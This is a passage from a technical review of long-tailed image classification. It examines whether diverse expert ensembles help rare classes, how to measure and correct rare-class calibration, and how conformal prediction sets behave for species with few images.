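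The tail result may also be fragile. In Li and Zhang's later comparison of confidence scores, the evidential score was almost as badly calibrated on the tail as an ordinary softmax.

### Do more diverse experts do better?

RIDE, SADE and BalPoE are all based on the idea that experts should differ. BalPoE also trained an ensemble of three balanced experts (λ = 0 for each), and that ensemble's results give some reason to doubt the idea. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and every network in it was trained with mixup.

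| Data set | One balanced expert | Three balanced experts | Three experts with different priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 100 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| ImageNet-LT, ResNeXt-50 | 55.2 | 59.5 | 59.8 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 69.9 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Going from one expert to three added between 4.3 and 5.0 points. Giving the three different priors added at most 0.3.

VICAL (Zhu et al., 2026) tested this systematically. In an experiment with three logit-adjustment strengths, diversity and ensemble accuracy were almost uncorrelated on CIFAR-100-LT. Zhu and colleagues also repeated the bias and variance measurements over 20 resampled training sets at the two ends of their diversity scale. Experts with identical priors and experts with very different priors had the same overall accuracy (49.9 per cent), bias (0.42) and variance (0.35). On few-shot classes, accuracy was 29.5 per cent with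 identical priors and 29.3 per cent with very different priors, and both had a bias of 0.65 and a variance of 0.48.

This result follows from BalPoE's theorem. Zhu and colleagues' experts had strengths of 1 − λ, 1 and 1 + λ, which average to 1 for any λ, so changing λ can make the experts' answers very different without changing the ensemble's prediction. In the example, the log-odds of −3.6, 1 and 5.6 have the same average as three experts that all gave 1.

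Zhu and colleagues explain the result with a formula from Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*:

error = noise + bias + variance − diversity.

Noise is the error that no model could avoid, and the bias and variance are averages over the members. More diversity doesn't always reduce the ensemble's error, even though the diversity term is subtracted, because the average bias and variance can change too. Suppose the right value is 1 and three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their average squared error is 0.31 and their spread around the mean is 0.06, so the ensemble's error is 0.25. If they predict 0, 0.5 and 1 instead, the spread rises to 0.17, but the average error rises to 0.42, so the ensemble's error is still 0.25. Wood and colleagues conclude that diversity is a trade-off to manage rather than a quantity to maximise.

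Their formula is exact for squared error and cross-entropy if the ensemble combines its members in the way that suits the loss, which for cross-entropy means averaging logits. It does not hold for the error rate, where the effect of disagreement depends on the true labels. A member that disagrees with the majority is wrong if the majority is right, but may be right if the majority is wrong. For most rare-class images in Wang and colleagues' cross-entropy experiment, most members were wrong, so lower variance alone would not have helped there.

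Zhu and colleagues got a clearer result with an extra loss term that could push the experts apart or pull them together. The more alike the experts' successes and failures were, the better the ensemble did (correlation 0.76). They suspect that pushing experts apart damages what each one learns. Abe and colleagues found similar harm in ensembles of large separate networks. RIDE's diversity term added 0.9 points, but it used a different formula and a different base loss, and nobody has shown which difference matters.

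VICAL trains its experts to agree. Each expert learns to give a blend of two distorted versions of an image the same prediction that a slowly updated copy of the network gives the two versions. When given a low-resolution copy of the image, each expert also learns to match the experts' average prediction, except where the average is wrong and the expert is right. On CIFAR-100-LT these steps raised accuracy from 55.6 to 59.1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to lower variance, but on few-shot classes the resampling test showed a larger fall in bias (0.65 to 0.59) than in variance (0.48 to 0.45), so their explanation is incomplete for these classes.

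### Weighting experts class by class

If experts are good at different classes, an ensemble could trust each one only where it is reliable. Lim (2026), in *CLEAR*, builds an ensemble on this idea, from up to 15 separately trained networks with no shared backbone. Each network trains on all the classes, but with a cap on the number of images per class that falls from one network to the next. Lim then scores expert m on class c by its smoothed precision,

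qₘ꜀ = (1 + number of correct predictions of c) / (2 + number of predictions of c),

and gives the expert a weight for that class proportional to exp(τ · qₘ꜀). An expert that predicted a class four times and was right three times scores 0.67. The ensemble adds up the experts' log-probabilities with these weights.

Trained with a balanced softmax loss, CLEAR reached 53.1 per cent overall accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT and 37.5 per cent on the few-shot classes. Adding a contrastive loss and a mild extra logit adjustment raised few-shot accuracy to 41.3 per cent, while overall accuracy was almost unchanged at 53.2 per cent. Lim reports only accuracy, not calibration.

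The class-wise weights probably contribute little to these tail results. Lim computes the precision on images that the cap excluded from an expert's training. If a class is smaller than the cap, no such images exist, and the score is computed on the training images instead. In this experiment the cap fell by 5 per cent per network, from 500 images to about 243 for the last of the 15. Only the 16 largest classes have more than 243 images, so the scores for the other 84 are always computed on training images. An expert that correctly classifies all five images of the smallest class, and assigns no other training image to it, scores 6/7. If every expert does this, the weights are equal and CLEAR reduces to ordinary logit averaging for that class.

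Lim acknowledges that these scores may be too optimistic. On Places-LT, making the weights depend more strongly on the scores lowered few-shot accuracy, which Lim attributes to noisy estimates for rare classes. Most of the overall gain came from the first few networks, and Lim suggests using five to eight as a reasonable compromise.

### Different priors are not different solutions

Li and Zhang's claim is about networks that fit the scarce data equally well but have learned different things about a rare class. SADE's head-heavy and tail-heavy experts, by contrast, differ because they have different objectives, and that difference alone moves accuracy on few-shot classes from 6.8 to 41.2 per cent. The shift comes from the class counts, which are known before training, and adds no information about what a rare bird looks like.

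Adjusting the logits for class priors corrects a bias that members of an ordinary ensemble share and that adding more random seeds doesn't remove. When an ensemble of differently adjusted experts does better on rare classes than a plain ensemble, the adjustment is the most likely reason, and a single network with logit adjustment gets much of the same benefit.

The three balanced experts in the BalPoE paper are a better test, since they share one objective and still gained about five points over a single expert. Some of that gain may be due to size. VICAL lists 66.1 million parameters for BalPoE on ImageNet-LT, against 38.3 million for RIDE and SADE. RIDE's first and largest gain was also no more than a larger single network would have given.

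If the gain came mainly from complementary solutions for scarce classes, it should also be largest on the tail, but published results are mixed. BalPoE with mixed priors beat a single balanced-softmax network by 8.2 points on the many-shot classes of CIFAR-100-LT, 8.8 on medium-shot classes and 0.3 on few-shot classes. On ImageNet-LT the gains were 4.1, 9.0 and 11.5 points. The baselines come from other papers and were trained without mixup, so neither comparison isolates the effect of averaging. Still, the CIFAR-100-LT result is hard to reconcile with this explanation, while the ImageNet-LT result is compatible with it.

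## Correcting and checking rare-class probabilities

Most papers on long-tailed classification report one ECE for the whole test set. That number can be low while the confidence for rare classes is badly wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin.

Suppose a network makes 200 predictions with a confidence of 0.70. It is right on 85 of the 100 that name a head class and 55 of the 100 that name a tail class. The accuracy in this bin is 140/200, or 0.70, which matches the confidence, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Yet the confidence is 15 points too low for the head classes and 15 points too high for the tail classes.

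### Calibration class by class

Class-wise ECE removes the cancellation between classes. For each class k, it sorts all n test images into bins by the probability the network gives to class k. It then compares this probability with the share of images in the bin that really belong to the class:

class-wise ECE = (1/K) Σₖ Σₘ (|Bₘₖ| / n) · |freqₖ(Bₘₖ) − confₖ(Bₘₖ)|.

Here Bₘₖ is the m-th bin for class k, freqₖ is the share of the bin's images that belong to the class, and confₖ is the average probability the network gave the class.

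Class-wise ECE is always small when there are many classes. On a balanced test set with 100 classes, a network that gives one class a probability of zero on every image has a calibration error of only one percentage point for that class. Doing the same for the 31 smallest classes of CIFAR-100-LT would add only 0.3 points to the class-wise ECE. A results table therefore needs a separate line for the average over the tail classes.

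Some papers instead split the ordinary ECE by class group. Li and Zhang's figures for head, medium and tail classes, like those for TLC, are probably computed by grouping the images by true class, as in accuracy tables. Even a perfectly calibrated network can then score badly. Suppose two species look identical in photographs, and 70 of 100 photographs show the first. A calibrated network gives the first species a probability of 0.70 every time. Its accuracy is 100 per cent on photographs of the first species and 0 on those of the second, so its confidence is off by 30 and 70 points. Part of RF-DLC's 16.7 per cent ECE on the tail could come from this grouping.

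Li and Zhang found the worst calibration on tail classes, but *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail* (Chen and Su, 2023) describes networks trained on long-tailed data as more over-confident about head classes. The sorting may also explain why these findings seem to conflict. When a network confidently mistakes a rare bird for a common one, the error counts against the tail when sorting by true class, but against the head when sorting by predicted class.

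### Low ECE from a nearly useless network

ECE also ignores how informative the predictions are. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from a synthetic data set with ten classes. Sarkar thinned the training classes to an imbalance of 30 to 1, left the test set balanced, and trained a small network with several losses, using five random seeds for each. The last row of the table gives calculated values for a model that assigns every class a probability of 0.1.

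| Loss | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.164 | 0.042 | 2.295 | 0.898 |
| Logit adjustment | 0.629 | 0.051 | 1.128 | 0.517 |
| Class-balanced loss | 0.628 | 0.058 | 1.158 | 0.514 |
| LDAM | 0.613 | 0.376 | 1.663 | 0.719 |
| Uniform guess | 0.100 | 0 | 2.303 | 0.900 |

The network trained with plain cross-entropy has the best ECE of the four trained networks, although it is barely better than guessing. Log loss and the Brier score reveal this problem because they penalize vague predictions, which ECE does not. Both are proper scores, meaning that the true probabilities give the best expected score. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared differences between the ten probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), so a uniform guess scores 0.9² + 9 · 0.1² = 0.90.

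These results may make cross-entropy look worse than it is. Sarkar kept the version of each network with the lowest log loss on a balanced validation set. That loss rises as a network learns the long-tailed class frequencies, so this selection rule may have picked a version from early in training.

For a single rare class k, one can average the squared error over all images, using (pₖ − 1)² for images of the class and pₖ² for the others. Scoring only the class's own images would have the same weakness as the stratified Brier score.

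### How many images a check needs

An accuracy a measured on n test images has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). The table gives this error for an accuracy of 30 per cent. It also gives the gap between confidence and accuracy that a perfectly calibrated network would show on average, by chance, if it made all n predictions with a confidence of 0.70.

| Test images | Standard error (points) | Average chance gap (points) |
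|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 21 |
| 5 | 20 | 17 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| 3,100 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Five images are too few to distinguish an accuracy of 30 per cent from one of 10 or 50. They also make a perfectly calibrated network appear miscalibrated by 17 points, because ECE counts chance gaps in either direction as errors. The last row corresponds to the 31 smallest classes of CIFAR-100-LT, pooled. Pooling gives a precise average for the group, but over-confidence on one class can cancel under-confidence on another.

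These numbers are for test images. Corrections also need held-out images, which normally come out of the training set. Setting aside one of a species' five photographs removes a fifth of the network's training data for that species.

### One temperature for a long-tailed data set

Temperature scaling, the standard correction for a single network, divides the logits by the number T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out images. With T = 2, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.51 instead of 0.67. The classes stay in the same order, so a single network's accuracy does not change.

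Chen and Su point out that the held-out images usually have the same long-tailed distribution as the training set, while the test set is balanced. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, the tail makes up 3 per cent of the held-out images and 31 per cent of the test set. Suppose a network gives every image a confidence of 0.90 and is right on 80 per cent of images from the larger classes and 30 per cent from the tail. Its accuracy is 78.5 per cent on the held-out images and 64.5 per cent on the test set.

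If each prediction is a choice between two classes, the best T for the held-out images is about 1.7, which lowers the confidence to 0.785. That is still 14 points too high on the test set, where the best T is about 3.7. Even with that T, the confidence is 15.5 points too low for the larger classes and 34.5 points too high for the tail, because a single T cannot raise confidence for the larger classes while lowering it for the tail.

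Chen and Su keep a single temperature but fit it to re-weighted images. Their method borrows information from head classes in five steps:

1. Fit a bell curve (a mean and a covariance) to the features of each class's training images, as they enter the last layer.
2. Measure the distance from each tail class's curve to every head class's curve, and turn the distances into shares that sum to one, with the largest shares for the closest head classes.
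3. Shift the tail class's mean and spread slightly towards the average of the head classes, using these shares. The tail class keeps a proportion α of its own statistics, which is 0.998 in the main experiments.
4. Weight each held-out tail image by its density under the shifted curve divided by its density under the original one, and keep the weights between 0.3 and 5. Head images have a weight of 1.
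5. Choose the T with the lowest weighted log loss.

On CIFAR-100-LT, the class "woman" borrows mostly from "girl" and "boy". The table gives the overall ECE, in per cent, of single networks on balanced test sets.

| Training set | No scaling | Ordinary temperature | Chen and Su |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, ratio 100 | 21.8 | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10-LT, ratio 50 | 17.4 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10-LT, ratio 10 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
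| CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 10 | 20.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-LT | 10.2 | 6.7 | 3.5 |

They report similar conclusions for a class-wise version of ECE. Ordinary temperature scaling already removes much of the error. It falls short most where the imbalance is strongest, as expected from the mismatch between the held-out and test images.

The reason the method works is less clear. Chen and Su assume that p(y | x) is the same in training and testing, but label shift changes it. Their weights also leave out the class frequencies, so a tail image can count at most five times as much as a head image, even when the head class is 100 times as large. The benefit may come from a larger T, since T rises as α falls. On CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 100, lowering α from 0.998 to 0.995 cut the ECE from 9.8 to 7.0 per cent. Borrowing equally from all head classes, whether similar or not, gave 8.1 per cent, about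 four fifths of the improvement over ordinary temperature scaling. Their comparison omits the simplest alternative, a baseline that weights held-out images by inverse class frequency.

### Preventing over-confidence during training

Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition*, changed the training instead. Their method, MiSLAS, is the single network that matched BalPoE's calibration, and it uses mixup in the first stage of training, before the balanced retraining of the last layer. The table shows the effect of mixup on a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT, in per cent, before they added the other parts of MiSLAS.

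| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | 45.7 | 13.7 |
| One stage, mixup | 45.5 | 8.0 |
| Two stages, no mixup | 50.3 | 9.0 |
| Two stages, mixup in the first | 51.7 | 5.6 |
| Two stages, mixup in both | 51.6 | 3.1 |

Mixup in the second stage did not reliably improve calibration. When Zhong and colleagues only rescaled the last layer's weight vectors instead of relearning them, adding mixup at that stage raised the ECE from 2.2 to 8.0 per cent. They therefore replaced second-stage mixup with label-aware smoothing.

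Instead of a probability of 1 for the correct class, label-aware smoothing asks for 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other K − 1 classes. The best logit lead is then finite:

log( (K − 1)(1 − ε) / ε ).

Label-aware smoothing trains the model to give the labelled class a probability of 1 − ε and to split ε equally among the other classes. The loss is lowest when the labelled class's logit exceeds each of the others by log((K − 1)(1 − ε)/ε), where K is the number of classes. With 100 classes, this gap is 6.8 for ε = 0.1 and 9.2 for ε = 0.01. Each class has its own ε, which is larger for classes with more images because Zhong and colleagues found that predicted probabilities for head classes bunched near 1. Since ε depends on class size, the correction does not adapt to a rare class that turns out to be over-confident.

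### Temperatures for an ensemble

Averaging calibrated networks tends to make an ensemble under-confident, so it matters how one fits the ensemble's temperature. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) compares giving each network its own temperature with choosing one shared temperature for the ensemble's averaged prediction. The comparison uses images (CIFAR-10), graphs of chemical compounds (NCI1), a forest-cover table (Covertype) and news articles (AG News), none of which is a standard long-tailed benchmark. The table gives the ensemble's ECE in per cent, with 5 per cent of the training data held out.

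| Data set | Networks | No scaling | Own temperatures | Shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| NCI1 | 4 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Covertype | 8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AG News | 8 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Separate temperatures made the ensemble worse than no scaling on three of the four tasks. A shared temperature was at least as good as separate ones on all four, but it was still worse than no scaling on NCI1, where the held-out set has only about 160 graphs. Scaling the logits before averaging gave nearly the same result as scaling the averaged prediction, the method Rahaman and Thiery recommend.

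The size of the held-out set is a problem for rare classes. Fitting the shared temperature on 50 held-out CIFAR-10 images raised the average log loss from 0.13 to 0.54, and the results varied hugely between runs. Holding out 20 per cent of the training images raised the error rate from 4.1 to 4.7 per cent. On CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100, holding out 5 per cent would give about 540 images, only about 16 of them from the 31 smallest classes.

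These experiments also compared temperature-scaled single networks with ensembles under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, single networks with their own temperatures had an average log loss of 0.161, against 0.134 for the unscaled ensemble and 0.133 for the scaled one. On NCI1, the corresponding figures were 0.465, 0.440 and 0.443. Temperature scaling did not lower the single networks' average log loss to that of the ensemble, partly because the ensemble was also more accurate.

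The evidence on long-tailed data is less direct. Li and Zhang did not fit temperatures, and Chen and Su tested only single networks. The comparison of MiSLAS with BalPoE involves different training recipes and does not show calibration on the tail. A cleaner test would fit separate temperatures to a single network and an ensemble on the same held-out images, then compare their log loss and tail calibration.

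### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee than a calibrated probability, but one that is easier to check. It returns a set of classes that contains the true class with at least a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. The network need not be calibrated, but the calibration images, a held-out set used to choose a threshold, must come from the same distribution as the test images.

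Suppose there are 99 calibration images. Each image's score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave its true class, and the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the threshold is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with class probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gets a set with the first two classes. The new image's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores, so 90 per cent of the time it ranks in the lowest 90 and the set contains the true class.

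The method works the same way with an ensemble's averaged probabilities, so average set size at equal coverage is a fair way to compare an ensemble with a single network.

However, the basic guarantee is for coverage averaged over all images, which weights each class by its frequency. The sets could therefore miss every image from the 31 smallest classes of CIFAR-100-LT and still reach 97 per cent coverage on data with the training frequencies.

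### Coverage for each class

A separate threshold for each class, fitted to that class's calibration images, guarantees 90 per cent coverage for every class. The guarantee also holds under label shift, where class frequencies change but the images within each class look the same. But a class needs at least nine calibration images to get a finite threshold. With n images, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is 0.9 · (n + 1) rounded up. With five images, k is six but there are only five scores, so the threshold is infinite and the class goes into every prediction set.

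*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) shows the effect on Pl@ntNet-300K, a naturally long-tailed collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species. The paper uses a ResNet-50 and a coverage target of 90 per cent.

| Threshold | Average set size | Species with coverage below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| One per species | 780 | 0 |
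| One for all, probabilities divided by class frequency | 2.57 | 180 |

The first method misses most images of 421 species. The second covers them, but its lists include most of the species in the data set, so they are too long to help anyone identify a plant.

The third method, proposed by Ding and colleagues, divides each probability by the class's training frequency before applying the usual procedure. This division is the same correction as logit adjustment. They prove that, given the true probabilities and frequencies, no method with the same average set size has higher macro-coverage, the average of the per-class coverages. But the 90 per cent guarantee still applies only to the average image, and coverage remains below 50 per cent for 180 species.

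They also weighted 33 at-risk species more heavily in the score. This raised those species' coverage, with only slightly larger sets and no visible loss for the others.

Another of their methods interpolates between the shared threshold and the per-species one. With 99 per cent of the weight on the per-species threshold, the average set shrinks from 780 species to 7.6. For a species with too few calibration images, the method replaces the infinite threshold with 1, the highest possible score. If the shared threshold is 0.85, the mixed one is 0.9985, so the set includes the species only if its predicted probability is at least 0.0015. Networks give most rare species far less than that on most images. Guaranteed coverage falls from 90 to 80 per cent, but measured coverage stays close to 90.

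Other work changes the promise or the network:

- *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) weights calibration examples by their label to guarantee macro-coverage itself. A few classes may still have poor coverage if others make up for it.
- *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) aims to narrow the gap in coverage between head and tail classes, and compares its method with the standard procedure on both groups.
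- Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Class Adaptive Conformal Training*, train the network to produce small sets, with a separate penalty for each class that grows while the class's sets are too large.

On a mildly imbalanced CIFAR-100-LT, Marani and colleagues reduced the average prediction set from 8.3 classes with cross-entropy to 3.0, while keeping overall coverage at 90 per cent. The average gap between a class's coverage and 90 per cent fell from 6.9 to 4.5 points. But they used the original, balanced calibration set, which a project with only five photographs of a species would not have.

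### Classes with no calibration images

Training often uses every image of a rare class, leaving none for calibration. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, predict a threshold for such a class from the network's last layer. For classes with enough calibration images, they measure how far each class's own threshold is from the shared one. A simple regression then predicts this offset from nine numbers, such as the length of the class's weight vector and its distance to the nearest other vectors. Classes whose weight vectors are close to others are easy to confuse, so they tend to need looser thresholds. The method shrinks the predicted offsets to about a tenth of their size, then adjusts all the thresholds together to restore the overall coverage.

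The method was tested on 300 ImageNet classes whose calibration images had been deleted. At the same average set size, it raised coverage of the worst class by 5.8 points (95 per cent interval 0.6 to 11.0). Thresholds based on the test labels raised coverage by 14.0 points, and none of eight existing methods had a gain distinguishable from zero. Grouping classes with similar weight vectors and fitting one threshold per group gave a gain of 5.4 points. Without the shrinking, the method did far worse than doing nothing.

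These classes lacked calibration images but not training images, so their weight vectors were well trained. When Octadion and colleagues distorted the vectors to the degree found in real rare species in Pl@ntNet-300K, the gain turned into a loss of 1.4 points. On iNaturalist 2018, the method always set the shrinking factor to zero, which left the shared threshold unchanged.

They also found that below about 35 test images per class, they measured no improvement in the worst class's coverage, even with thresholds based on the test labels. Chance explains much of this. Suppose 1,000 classes each have a true coverage of 90 per cent and three test images. The chance that a given class misses all three is 0.1 per cent, so there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one class appears to have zero coverage. The median class had three held-out images in Pl@ntNet-300K and two in iNaturalist 2018.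 When they kept only the 98 Pl@ntNet species with at least 75 test images, they could measure a gain of 1.9 points on the held-out ones. For the other 983 species, there are too few photographs to tell whether any correction works.
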